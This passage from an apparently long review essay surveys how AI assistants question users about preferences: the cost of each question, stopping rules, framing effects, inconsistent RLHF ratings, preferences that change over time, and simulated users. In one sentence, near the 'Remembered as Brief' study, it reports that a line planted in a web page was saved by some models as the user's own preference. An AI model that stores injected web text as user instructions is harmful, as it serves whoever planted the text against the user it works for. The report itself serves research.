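$$P(\text{at most } b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

With a limit of 15, only 19% of simulated users would stop within five questions. This may be one reason training with impatient users didn't help. M R and colleagues suggest a better simulation could make patience depend on how much the user has left to say.

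People seem to welcome a few questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. These participants rated the extra effort at only 2.8 out of 7 and were more satisfied with the assistant than the other half (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7). They also asked for fewer changes based on personal preference, which suggests that their answers had helped the assistant learn what they wanted.

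But people who had answered questions checked the replies less carefully, spending 55 seconds reading each one, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. The researchers had planted a mistake in two of every three replies, such as a lock that would arrive after the user's deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They were most likely to miss mistakes on the topics the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants to install the lock themselves and follow that preference, but still choose one that would arrive too late.

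Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because people felt understood or because the replies suited them better. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money. Still, satisfaction ratings alone would not have revealed this drawback.

### Ask, relax or act

Some questions can't help, even if the user is willing to answer them. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations. Let $\Gamma(p)$ be the set of actions acceptable if the user's preferences are $p$.

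- If at least one action is in $\Gamma(p)$ for every $p$ the user might have, the assistant should take it without asking.
- If every possible $p$ has an acceptable action but no action suits them all, the assistant should ask.
- If no action meets the user's requirements, the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

For instance, a user may want to arrive by 6 p.m. and pay at most €60, but the cheapest trip that arrives in time costs €70. Asking how much they value comfort won't produce a cheaper trip. The assistant should instead ask whether they could pay €10 more.

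Li and colleagues tested models on 4,320 such tasks, including meeting scheduling and apartment choice. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted without asking. Claude 5 Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors on tasks of that kind. The older models in PrefDisco usually asked too few questions, but the missing preference was much more obvious in Li and colleagues' tasks.

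In a further test, the researchers used pairs of similar tasks, where only one task in each pair required a question or a change. When they specified in the instructions exactly what an answer had to contain, the share of pairs on which GPT-6 Astra made both decisions correctly rose from 77% to 98%. Some unnecessary questions may therefore come from vague instructions rather than poor judgement about the user.

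### A stopping rule

The three-way test ignores how much is at stake. It recommends a question even if the wrong choice would cost the user only 10 cents. A better rule is to ask only while the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the cost to the user:

$$\max_q \big[\text{VOI}(q) - c(q)\big] > 0$$

Here $\text{VOI}(q)$ is the value of information from question $q$, and $c(q)$ is its cost. (VISTA's stopping rule compares questions only with one another, so it leaves out the user's effort.)

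A question costs the user more than time. Suppose it takes 20 seconds and the user's time is worth €12 an hour, so the time costs about 7 cents. If there is a 2% chance that the question makes the user give up, and the assistant's help is worth €40 to them, that adds 80 cents. Less careful checking also adds to the cost. If one reply in ten contains a mistake that would cost €30, and the user accepts 13 percentage points more of these mistakes, that adds 39 cents, or about 20 cents for each of two questions. The total is €1.07 per question. All these figures except the 13 points are illustrative, but they show how time could be the smallest part of the cost.

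In the earlier choice between a 3-hour trip for €120 and an 8-hour trip for €60, asking which one the user prefers was worth about €10. If the user picks the 3-hour trip, asking again would be worth nothing, because the opposite answer would only leave the two trips tied again.

The assistant could learn more from a clearer question, such as one about a longer journey on which paying €120 more saves 10 hours. This also tests whether the user values an hour at more than €12, but the difference between the options is twice as large, so users make fewer errors. The table assumes that β is 0.05 per euro and that errors are independent.

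| Answers so far | Next question | Value | Decision at a cost of €1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €60 to save 5 hours | €9.90 | Ask |
| Fast | €120 to save 10 hours | €3.50 | Ask |
| Fast, fast | €120 to save 10 hours | €0 | Book the fast trip |
| Fast, slow | €120 to save 10 hours | €3.30 | Ask |

The number of questions depends on the answers, and a user who contradicts themselves gets an extra question. Fatigue can end the questioning sooner. If it lowered β by 41% after the first answer, the second question would be worth only about €1, slightly less than it costs.

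The rule takes into account only the next question, so it can stop too early, as in the example with the six towns. It also needs an estimate of the user's patience, which the assistant can revise during the conversation. For example, a user who replies "just book something" clearly has little patience for another question.

### Spreading questions over many visits

A question that isn't worth asking for a single trip may be worth asking if the assistant can reuse the answer. For example, a question that costs €1.07 and improves each booking by 50 cents is worth asking if the answer will improve ten bookings, but not if it will improve only one. The assistant can then ask one or two questions per visit and build up a profile without a long interview.

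Splitting a survey has not always worked. Hanson and colleagues describe a study in which Peytchev and others divided a 30-minute questionnaire into two 15-minute parts. The response rate for the two parts combined was lower than for the long version. Survey researchers have to persuade people to come back for the second part, but an assistant's user returns anyway to book the next trip.

Spreading questions out avoids fatigue but may also lose the benefits of practice. An assistant that asks one question per visit collects only first answers, which were the slowest and among the least reliable in Johnson and Orme's surveys. Practice may carry over to some extent, since the relative importance of brand and price shifted much less during the survey when respondents had just done another conjoint exercise. It is less clear whether practice lasts the weeks or months between two trips. Survey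 designers sometimes add warm-up questions and discard the answers, but an assistant whose users answer about three questions would lose much of its data that way.

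## Do the answers depend on how a question is put?

Even a rested, attentive user may answer differently when the wording changes. Suppose a user comparing trips in a plain table values an hour at €36. If the assistant instead asks "Would you pay €160 more to arrive 5 hours earlier?", the user thinks about the expense and answers as if an hour were worth €28. If it asks "Would you arrive 5 hours later to save €160?", the user thinks about the lost time and answers as if an hour were worth €44.

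Most of the methods so far treat an answer as a fixed preference plus random error. Wording adds a third term. If each answer gives an estimate $a_i$ of the value of an hour, then

$$a_i = v + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $v$ is the user's preference, $b$ is the shift that the wording causes and $\varepsilon_i$ is the random error. Averaging $n$ answers shrinks only the random error, so the typical distance from $v$ is

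$$\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the random error in one answer. If $\sigma$ is €8 and the wording has no effect, this distance falls from €4 after 4 answers to €1 after 64. If every question uses the first wording, which shifts answers by €8, it falls only from €8.90 to €8.10. The system will still become more and more confident, because the answers agree with one another.

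### When the same person answers both ways

Many people choose a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of €10 over one with a 20% chance of €50. But if they own both and have to name a selling price for each, many ask more for the second, say €12 against €8. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in 1971. A common explanation is that people focus more on the chance of winning when they choose and more on the size of the prize when they name a price.

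No set of fixed utilities fits both answers. A system that asked only for choices would infer that the person prefers the first ticket, and one that asked only for prices would infer the opposite. A system that asked for both might infer that the person values the tickets about equally and answers carelessly, even if they would answer each question the same way every time.

Describing an outcome as a gain or a loss can also reverse people's choices. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the description said that 400 people would die under the certain option, only 22% chose it. Whether a survey found that people avoid risks or seek them would therefore depend on which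 wording it used.

Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed, explains some of these effects by the order of people's thoughts. According to the theory, people form a judgement by asking themselves questions one at a time, and they think of more reasons in response to the first question than to later ones. They first used it to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Sellers supposedly think first about the object's good points, and buyers about its drawbacks.

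Researchers tested this by having people list their thoughts. On a scale from −1 (all the drawbacks come first) to 1 (all the good points come first), sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so both tended to start with the good points, but buyers less strongly. When researchers told people to start with the side they would normally leave for later, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices shrank or disappeared.

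If the theory is right, an assistant can influence the user before it shows any options. The fast trip may look better if the assistant first asks what the user would do with five free hours than if it first asks about their budget.

### Is there a preference before the question?

Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. If so, there may be no $v$ for the system to find. The user has three answers, €28, €36 and €44, and the one from the table isn't necessarily more genuine than the others.

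In 1996 the economist Charles Plott defended the idea that people have stable preferences. He argued that they discover what they want through practice and real incentives, so their first responses to an unfamiliar problem are a poor guide to their preferences. Some of the survey evidence fits this. The Danish travellers' habit of picking the left-hand option faded quickly, and in conjoint surveys most of the shift from brand to price had happened by the fourth question.

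The two views probably suit different decisions. People who take the train every month find out whether they mind changing trains at midnight. But people deciding which patient gets a kidney usually get no such feedback, and practice may only settle them into one way of looking at the problem.

People who rate AI answers may often lack a settled preference too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of the kind that companies use to train reward models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The PRISM data set contained 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions.

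The researchers call this a non-attitude, where the person has no opinion but has to answer. They distinguish it from a constructed preference. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

This distinction matters when a system can ask only a few questions. If a user's choice depends on which of two considerations they have in mind, both probably matter to them. If they pick one option in 75% of contexts, the system can treat that as a weak preference. But if they have no opinion, the system should use a sensible default and save its questions for something else.

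Another data set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are. It includes three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to have the same meaning. When one person rated both requests in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person rated two requests for help with bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only three pairs, and phrases like "boron levels" may have confused some people.

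The less consistent half of the raters also scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did, and excluding highly inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is unknown whether excluding these people would produce a better reward model.

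### One framed answer can steer the rest

Wording is a particular problem for adaptive questioning. Suppose the assistant estimates how much the user values an hour by repeatedly halving a range of €0 to €64. It first asks whether they would pay €160 more to arrive 5 hours earlier, which tests €32 an hour. With this wording, they act as if an hour were worth €28, so they say no, and the assistant rules out everything above €32.

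Even if the assistant then switches to plain tables, with which the user values an hour at €36, it will only test €16, €24, €28, €30 and €31. The user picks the fast trip every time, and the assistant concludes that an hour is worth between €31 and €32. The six answers are consistent, so nothing suggests that the first one was misleading. A fixed questionnaire with one question for each euro would also have asked about €33, €34 and €35, and those answers would have contradicted the first one.

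A method that allows for wrong answers may test values above €32 again, but retesting helps only if the wording changes. If every question asks the user to pay more, the method will settle on €28.

Adaptive questioning also makes it harder to compare people. If everyone answers the same questions in the same order, the wording may shift all their answers by a similar amount, and we can still see how people differ. In an adaptive interview, each person gets a different sequence, so the effects of order can be mistaken for differences in taste.

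The Bayesian reply to the charge of selection bias assumes that the second answer depends only on the second question and the person's preferences. If the first question changed how the person thinks about the second, this assumption is false, and the system would need to model that influence too.

### Moral answers that change

In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people changed their answers to controversial pairs of patients even though the researchers varied only the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left. In the larger study, 52 people completed enough questions for the analysis, and only five of them always gave the same answers to all six pairs repeated in every session.

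On the controversial pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause of the inconsistency. People were also less consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims to the kidney. This is awkward for adaptive methods, because close cases are the most informative about how a person weighs the features. Some of these people may have been indifferent between the two patients.

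The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. The figure was 89% for a simulated person who followed fixed rules without error. The gap between 80% and 73% probably understates how consistent people are, because each model in the first comparison used one session, while those in the second used all of a person's sessions and so contained less noise. But the gap between 80% and 89% suggests that people changed how they made decisions from one session to the next.

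Keswani and colleagues used simulations to test how such changes affect adaptive questioning. Their simulated people weighed either 5 or 10 features and changed their priorities after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some began to consider only one feature, some considered more, and others switched to completely new priorities.

Before the change, adaptive questions did better than random ones. With 5 features, the better of two adaptive methods usually did better than random questions again within about 20 comparisons of the change. With 10 features and a late change, adaptive questions often did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse. The simulated system gave all answers equal weight. It might have recovered faster if it had given older answers less weight.

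In the simulations, the better adaptive method kept its advantage when people had fixed priorities but sometimes gave the wrong answer, even if errors were common. The advantage almost disappeared when the priorities themselves varied at random from question to question, which is closer to what Slovic described. If people construct their preferences anew for each question, choosing questions adaptively may not reduce the number needed by much.

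### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit the model instead of making the model fit people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did this with a delivery game. Each move took away one point, a coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. Players watched two short stretches of driving and said which they preferred.

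Suppose one video clip shows a car picking up a coin but driving away from the goal, and another shows a car driving straight towards the goal. Christiano and colleagues trained their reward models on video clips by assuming that people prefer the clip with more points, which here is the first. An alternative is to assume that people prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by how many points each move loses compared with the best possible play. This favours the second clip. If people judge by decisions but the system is trained as if they were counting points, it will learn the wrong reward.

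The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use one rule or the other:

- **Showing the numbers.** People saw either the points in each clip or the points thrown away, without instructions to use them. There were about 40 people in each group, and their answers fitted the corresponding rule better than those of a control group did.
- **Teaching the rule.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two numbers and practised with feedback. Their answers also fitted better.
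- **Changing the question.** The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question that suggested one of the rules. This helped only for some rules in some versions of the game.

People who had learned to count points in one game still used that rule when they judged another, but people who had learned to judge decisions didn't use theirs, perhaps because it was harder and had tired them out.

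Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could check the results because they had told participants how the game was scored, so they knew which reward the system should learn. Nobody has this information about a user's own values, so it is hard to tell whether training the user has clarified their answers or changed what they want.

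Answers that match the rule more closely don't always help the system learn better rewards. People who had learned to count points gave such answers, but the system learned comparatively poor rewards from them.

Whether such training distorts people's answers depends on what it teaches. Telling users to judge a trip from door to door makes the question clearer, but telling them to ignore comfort because the software only models price and time leaves out something they care about. One test would be whether the training also improves predictions of choices people later make without using the rule they learned.

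### Stated values and behaviour

People may give the same answer however a question is worded and still act differently. Keswani and colleagues mention research on this "value–action gap", which suggests that values are generally stable but people apply them inconsistently.

The gap can be deliberate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

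Xu and colleagues, who developed VISTA, are more optimistic. They argue that a person's priorities among values hold across situations, so a system can learn them once and reuse them. In one test, answers to 18 abstract statements about what the world is like improved predictions of people's opinions on medicine, science and risk by 2 percentage points. This is some evidence for a lasting profile, but the improvement is small, and the test used only survey answers, so it doesn't show whether the profile would predict what people do. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found most of the variation in users' behaviour came from their current state rather than lasting traits.

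Suppose a user says they want to fly less but flew on their last five trips. The bookings don't show whether the user had no alternative or chose convenience and now wants help to stop. An assistant that learns only from past bookings will keep offering flights, and one that learns only from the stated value may hide a flight the user needs. The assistant should probably ask whether to look for trains first, even when they are slower.

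### When preferences change afterwards

A user's answer can be accurate when given and wrong six months later. HorizonBench tests whether an AI can keep up with such changes, using 360 simulated users whose preferences change after events such as a new job. The users mention the event but never restate the preference. One user likes philosophical discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct advice. The AI reads about six months of conversations and picks which of five replies suits the user now.

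The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and most models did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the original preference more than a third of the time, compared with the quarter expected from picking at random among the four wrong replies.

These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. The researchers kept only questions that five language models had all answered wrongly without seeing the conversations, so the correct reply often looks unlikely. The correct answer also depends on how an event affects someone in the simulation. In one example, a restaurant owner stops wanting stories and starts wanting step-by-step plans after she announces that she is running for city council, though a real person might well go on liking stories. The reply that counts as a step-by-step plan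 is also mostly a metaphor about the Liberty Bell.

A more realistic aim is to notice when a preference has become doubtful and check it. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between assistants' replies in 500 conversations. When the user's preference was clear, people chose replies that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When the evidence had become ambiguous, they chose such replies only 8.5% of the time, and 82% of the time they chose replies that asked about the preference, confirmed it or offered alternatives. Real users may be less keen on extra questions, because they would have to answer them, whereas the people choosing were only reading someone else's conversation.

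The eight models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly acted on the old preference anyway. This was the main approach in 59% of their replies when the preference was ambiguous and in 52% when newer evidence contradicted it. The models could usually pick a suitable reply from a list of four, but they often failed to write one. Explaining the possible approaches in the prompt didn't reliably help, though training did.

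Assistants can also act on stored preferences that are out of date. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark of assistants' memory, GPT-5.5 with a written memory relied on expired preferences in 26% of tests. The weakest system, which looks up stored facts by topic, did so in 51%. *TRACE* (2026) describes a user who once liked predictable outings but had since begun exploring unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. When the user asked about a tour with a minute-by-minute schedule, the assistant had both facts in memory but still relied on the old preference.

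Assistants can also apply a preference to questions the user never had in mind. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that an instruction like "keep it brief" can lead assistants to leave critical information out of later answers about health or money, usually without telling the user. The instruction may not have come from the user at all. When the researchers planted a line in a web page, two of the five models tested always saved it as the user's own preference.

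### Checking for the effects of wording

The most direct remedy is to vary the wording. In the opening example, one wording lowers the value of an hour by €8 and the other raises it by €8, so using each half the time would cancel the shifts. Real shifts are rarely equal and opposite, but the difference between the answers at least shows that the wording affects them.

A single user gives too few answers for a service to measure the effect of wording well. With two answers in each wording and a typical random error of €8 per answer, the measured difference of €16 would have a typical error of €8. A service with many users can assign wordings at random and measure the average shift across all of them. It can then correct for this average, although some people will be more sensitive to wording than others.

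An assistant can also check whether the wording would change its decision. In the original choice between a 3-hour and an 8-hour trip, the fast trip is better if the user values an hour at more than €12. €28, €36 and €44 are all above that threshold, so the assistant can book the fast trip whatever the wording. If the fast trip cost €160 more than the slow one, the threshold would be €32 and the decision would depend on the wording, so it would be worth asking a second question with the opposite wording.

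Repeating a question after some time can reveal that a user had no opinion or has changed their mind. Each repeat uses up part of the question budget. An assistant with memory can wait for a later visit, when the user is less likely to remember their first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that researchers collecting ratings repeat only a small share of questions. They warn that consistency checks can't detect a person who always understands a word differently from everyone else. If "helpful" means "informative" to one user and "comforting" to another, both may answer consistently, so the assistant should ask about concrete examples.

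Bose and colleagues recommend showing users their inferred preferences, which can also reveal the effects of wording. *TransMem* (2026), a paper on a memory system that records how preferences change, recommends letting users delete stored preferences as well. But a profile also frames the user's preferences, and some users will accept it because it sounds plausible. Zheng and colleagues found that people checked an assistant's replies less carefully after answering its questions. An abstract statement such as "You value your time highly" is especially easy to agree with. It is better to show what follows from the profile, for example "I'd book the faster train for €160 more, because you seem to value an hour at over €32."

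## Can informative questions fit into natural conversation?

A travel assistant that wants to learn what a user cares about could start in two ways:

- "Would you rather take a 3-hour trip for €120 or an 8-hour trip for €60?"
- "What matters to you on this trip?"

The first question is a balanced choice, and the assistant may have invented both trips. With the four equally likely values of an hour used earlier, the answer provides about 0.32 bits. The assistant can calculate the update exactly. The user only has to compare four numbers, though they may wonder why the assistant is asking about trips they can't book.

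Suppose the user answers the second question with "I'd like it to be quick, but not too expensive." How much this reveals about the value they place on an hour depends on which people tend to give that answer. If people who value an hour at more than €12 are 1.5 times as likely to say it as other people, the probability that this user is one of them rises from 50% to 60%, and the reply provides 0.03 bits. If they are four times as likely, the probability rises to 80% and the reply provides 0.28 bits. Nobody has measured this ratio, and the user could have phrased the reply in many other ways, each with its own ratio.

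But the user might also say, "My grandmother is coming, and she can't manage stairs." That could rule out half the trips, and asking the user to choose between price and duration would not have revealed it. So the open question helps the assistant find out what else it should consider, even though it is a poor way to measure a trade-off the assistant already knows about. It also takes more effort to answer, because the user has to think of the stairs without a reminder.

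### Questions people ask and questions they can answer

*Question Asking as Program Generation* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2017) studied the questions people ask in a version of Battleship. Participants saw a partly uncovered board and asked a question to help find the hidden ships. The researchers translated these questions into small computer programs so they could calculate each question's expected information gain. Their model of which questions people ask combined information gain with other features, such as the question's length and the type of answer. People generally preferred short questions.

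Short questions can still be very informative. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), which uses the same game, points out that asking for the position of a ship's top-left corner can provide far more than one bit. If 20 squares are equally likely, the answer provides 4.3 bits.

In Battleship, however, anyone who can see the board can read off the answer. "What is an hour worth to you?" would also provide several bits of information if users knew the answer, but most don't.

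*Soliciting User Preferences in Conversational Recommender Systems via Usage-related Questions* (Kostric, Balog and Radlinski, 2021) suggests asking users how they plan to use a product, because they know this. A first-time hiker with no opinion on tread depth can still say where they will be walking. The method finds sentences in product reviews that mention a use, and a language model turns them into questions. If a reviewer wrote that a pair of boots kept their feet dry on a week-long trek in Scotland, the question might be "Will you be walking in wet conditions for several days?"

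The researchers showed that their method could find suitable sentences and turn them into questions. Better recommendations also depend on whether the system can work out which features suit the use a person describes. If it wrongly assumes that everyone who walks in wet conditions wants heavy waterproof boots, it will make bad recommendations to some people even when they find the question easy and answer it accurately.

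Closed questions also remind people of things they would not have mentioned. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) tested a programming assistant that asks users about design decisions. Nine participants said its questions raised points they hadn't thought of, and one estimated that they would have missed at least five decisions without the questions. The questions also helped people express vague ideas, since recognising an idea is easier than recalling it and putting it into words.

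### Letting a language model ask

The best-known test of open questions is GATE (generative active task elicitation), from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4, a model from 2023, questioned some of the 388 participants for up to five minutes, using open questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about concrete examples, depending on the group. Other participants spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences.

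GPT-4 then read each conversation or description and predicted the person's answers to new cases. There were three tasks:

- **Articles.** Would the person like to read each of 16 online articles?
- **Morality.** Would they consider it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations?
- **Email addresses.** Would they consider each of 54 strings of text a valid address?

The researchers measured how much the conversation raised the probability that GPT-4 gave the person's actual answers. They added up this improvement over the five minutes, so a method scored higher if the improvement came early. Open questions did significantly better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses. For articles, they also did better than having people label examples from a large collection.

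In the moral task, open questions only matched the written descriptions. With about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The questions raised more new considerations for people in this task than in the articles task. Perhaps this didn't improve the predictions because people had no settled view on considerations they had just encountered.

Part of the advantage was speed, since the differences between methods were smaller and often not significant after the full five minutes. The result for email addresses also depended on which model made the predictions. When GPT-4o made predictions from the same conversations, open questions still led for articles but fell behind for email addresses.

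People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and usually less so. Yes-or-no questions and concrete examples took the least effort, but they were not the most informative.

People who wrote descriptions also overestimated how much they had covered. In the articles task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

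A model that asks open questions can also get stuck on one topic. In a further test with Mixtral, an older open model, one person mentioned that they loved post-apocalyptic fiction. The model was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the person asked to talk about running instead, the model asked whether they had read about how running builds resilience in emergencies. Calculating information gain would probably have prevented this, because there is little left to learn about a topic after a few questions.

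### An algorithm chooses and a model finds the words

OPEN, an early attempt to add such a calculation, comes from Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. It also learned which news articles people wanted to read:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features an article can have, such as being about science, and ranks them by likely importance. The ranking determines the prior.
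2. An algorithm considers imaginary articles with two of these features each. There are 45 such combinations and therefore 990 possible pairs. It picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.
3. GPT-4 turns this pair into a question and writes an example article for each side.
4. The user picks one, and the algorithm updates its probabilities with the logit rule.

BED-LLM also calculates information gain, but it chooses among questions the language model has already written. In OPEN, the algorithm selects the content of each question, and the language model only phrases it.

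Handa and colleagues tested this on groups of about 40 people, who answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of New York Times articles. OPEN learned more from its comparisons than from comparisons that GPT-4 had chosen by itself. Predictions were significantly worse when people saw only the lists of features and had to work out the question themselves, and one participant was "thoroughly confused".

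The study also compared two ways of using the answers. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than comparisons. But the best results came from combining OPEN's own comparisons with its probability model, which can't process open replies. So the open replies may have contained more information, but the system could use the comparisons more fully.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably make better use of a conversation. A more lasting limitation is that OPEN treats each feature as either present or absent, so it can ask whether a user prefers a fast trip to a cheap one, but not whether saving 5 hours is worth €60. Someone who values an hour at €16 would pay €60 to save 5 hours but not €100, so they could honestly answer "fast" or "cheap" depending on the prices they had in mind.

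### From broad to narrow

The order of questions also matters in conversation. It would be odd for an assistant to ask about special effects before it knows whether the user likes action films. A training method from Montazeralghaem and colleagues at Google teaches a model to ask broad questions before narrow ones.

The method removes entries from user profiles one at a time, starting with the most specific. The model learns by restoring them in reverse order, so it starts with the general ones.

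The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 7B, on profiles of people's film tastes. It learned to ask about genre and period first, then directors and visual style, and finally details such as humour and special effects. The researchers compared the text of the profile rebuilt after up to ten questions with the original. The overlap was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model.

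This score gives every part of the profile equal weight, even parts that wouldn't affect a recommendation. A broad question is often a good start because it helps the assistant choose the next one, but a specific question can be more useful. If a user has to be at a funeral by 2 p.m., the arrival time matters more than whether they generally prefer trains or coaches.

Performance also depended heavily on the simulated user. An untrained Gemini model in that role often failed to find answers that were in the profile, and performance improved when the researchers trained a second model to answer instead. Real users don't have a written profile to search, and researchers can't train them to answer better.

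### Turning a conversation into rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which turns a conversation into a short list of rules. CLIPR first looks at examples of requests it may have to handle, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich." If the possible drinks differ in temperature and the user hasn't mentioned temperature, CLIPR can ask about it. This keeps the questions focused on differences that could affect a decision.

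In a study with 30 people, CLIPR and GATE learned kitchen preferences by asking up to five open questions. A third method, CIPHER, learned from corrections to its decisions. The table shows how often each method then made the preferred choice.

| Method | Situations like the examples | New kinds of situation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE | 69.5% | 85.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 80.5% |

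CLIPR's lead over GATE was significant only in the familiar situations. Some of that lead may come from CLIPR's ability to ask for clarification later if its accuracy dropped unexpectedly, rather than from the rules. All but one participant agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately, though people can be too quick to accept a plausible profile.

Users can easily read and correct rules, but writing a rule can change the meaning of what the user said. In one conversation, a user said to avoid caffeine after 2 p.m., but CLIPR wrote a rule to avoid it after lunch. A rule such as "prefer healthier snacks" also leaves out how much the user would give up for a healthier snack. A rule without that information may be enough for choosing between fruit and biscuits, but not for deciding whether to pay €60 more for a faster trip.

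### Combining different kinds of answer

*GUIDE* uses both free text and structured questions to update the same probabilities. By default, it keeps 200 candidate descriptions of what the user may want, each with a weight. After an answer $y$ to question $q$, it updates the weight $w_i$ of each candidate $\theta_i$:

$$\log w_i \leftarrow \log w_i + \log P(y \mid \theta_i, q)$$

Before rescaling, this is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. For a choice between two options, the logit rule gives the probability. For free text, a language model scores how strongly the reply supports each consideration, such as low risk or low fees, and GUIDE converts the scores into an update of limited size.

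In the trip example, suppose the reply "quick, but not too expensive" raises the probability that an hour is worth more than €12 to the user from 50% to 60%. If the user then picks the 3-hour trip, the probability rises to 86%, compared with 81% from the choice alone. The reply therefore helps a little, if the language model has correctly estimated how strong the evidence from it is.

GUIDE can also ask which of two considerations matters more, or whether the user has a firm rule. It scores all these questions by how much they should reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the options. A language model then puts the highest-scoring question into words.

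The researchers tested GUIDE on five simulated investors choosing from 75 portfolios. After one turn, its average regret was 0.28, compared with 0.68 for OPEN. But a version of GUIDE that asked only for comparisons during its main questioning phase did equally well at this point, so the early lead over OPEN came mainly from GUIDE's prior and its initial search for relevant considerations.

Mixing question types helped somewhat in the first five turns but sometimes hurt after that. For two of the investors, regret rose and fell with mixed questions, while the version with only comparisons kept improving and ended with lower regret. This may be because GUIDE misjudges how much some kinds of answer reveal, so a late question that looks informative can make a good estimate worse. The test favoured GUIDE because the simulated investors had additive preferences, as its model assumes.

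### What simulated users get wrong

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vehicles. The AI has incomplete records, and an "operator" knows the missing facts, for instance that one vehicle must be back by 10 a.m.

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions. They could see the facts the AI was missing and whether a plan would work. But when the AI proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. A language model playing the operator with ordinary instructions left out the fact in 7% of such replies. If omissions were independent, the AI would need an average of 1.8 replies to learn the fact from a person and 1.1 from the language model.

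The 43% applies only to replies after a wrong plan, so it doesn't mean that people withhold nearly half of what an assistant asks about. The information involved was also facts about a job rather than tastes. Omissions could be more common with tastes, because the user may not know what is wrong with a suggestion.

The AI's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 48% with the simulated user. The final plan was unworkable in 8% of sessions with people and 6% with the simulated user. People's replies were shorter but revealed slightly more facts on average, which may explain why the AI's first plans were better with them. A simulated user can make a task harder at one stage and easier at another, so a simple correction can't fix this.

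Tang and colleagues also built a simulated operator that imitates real operators' habits. It left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. Across 11 measures, its replies differed from people's about half as much as the ordinary simulation's did.

One experiment tested whether models ask about the right things. Some missing facts had a "twin", a similar fact that made no difference to the best plan. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 39% of the relevant facts and 27% of the twins. On 17 larger tasks, the figures were 24% and 21%. So a question can sound sensible without being useful for the decision. However, the operators were only supposed to answer questions about specific objects, so the AI couldn't benefit from asking "Is there anything else I should know?" A real dispatcher might well have answered that question with the fact that mattered.

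Simulated users may also know their preferences too early. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes someone setting up a voice assistant who accepted a Colombian voice, had problems with it, and then asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. The simulated version of this user asked for the final choice straight away. A system tested on such users never encounters a preference that forms during the conversation.

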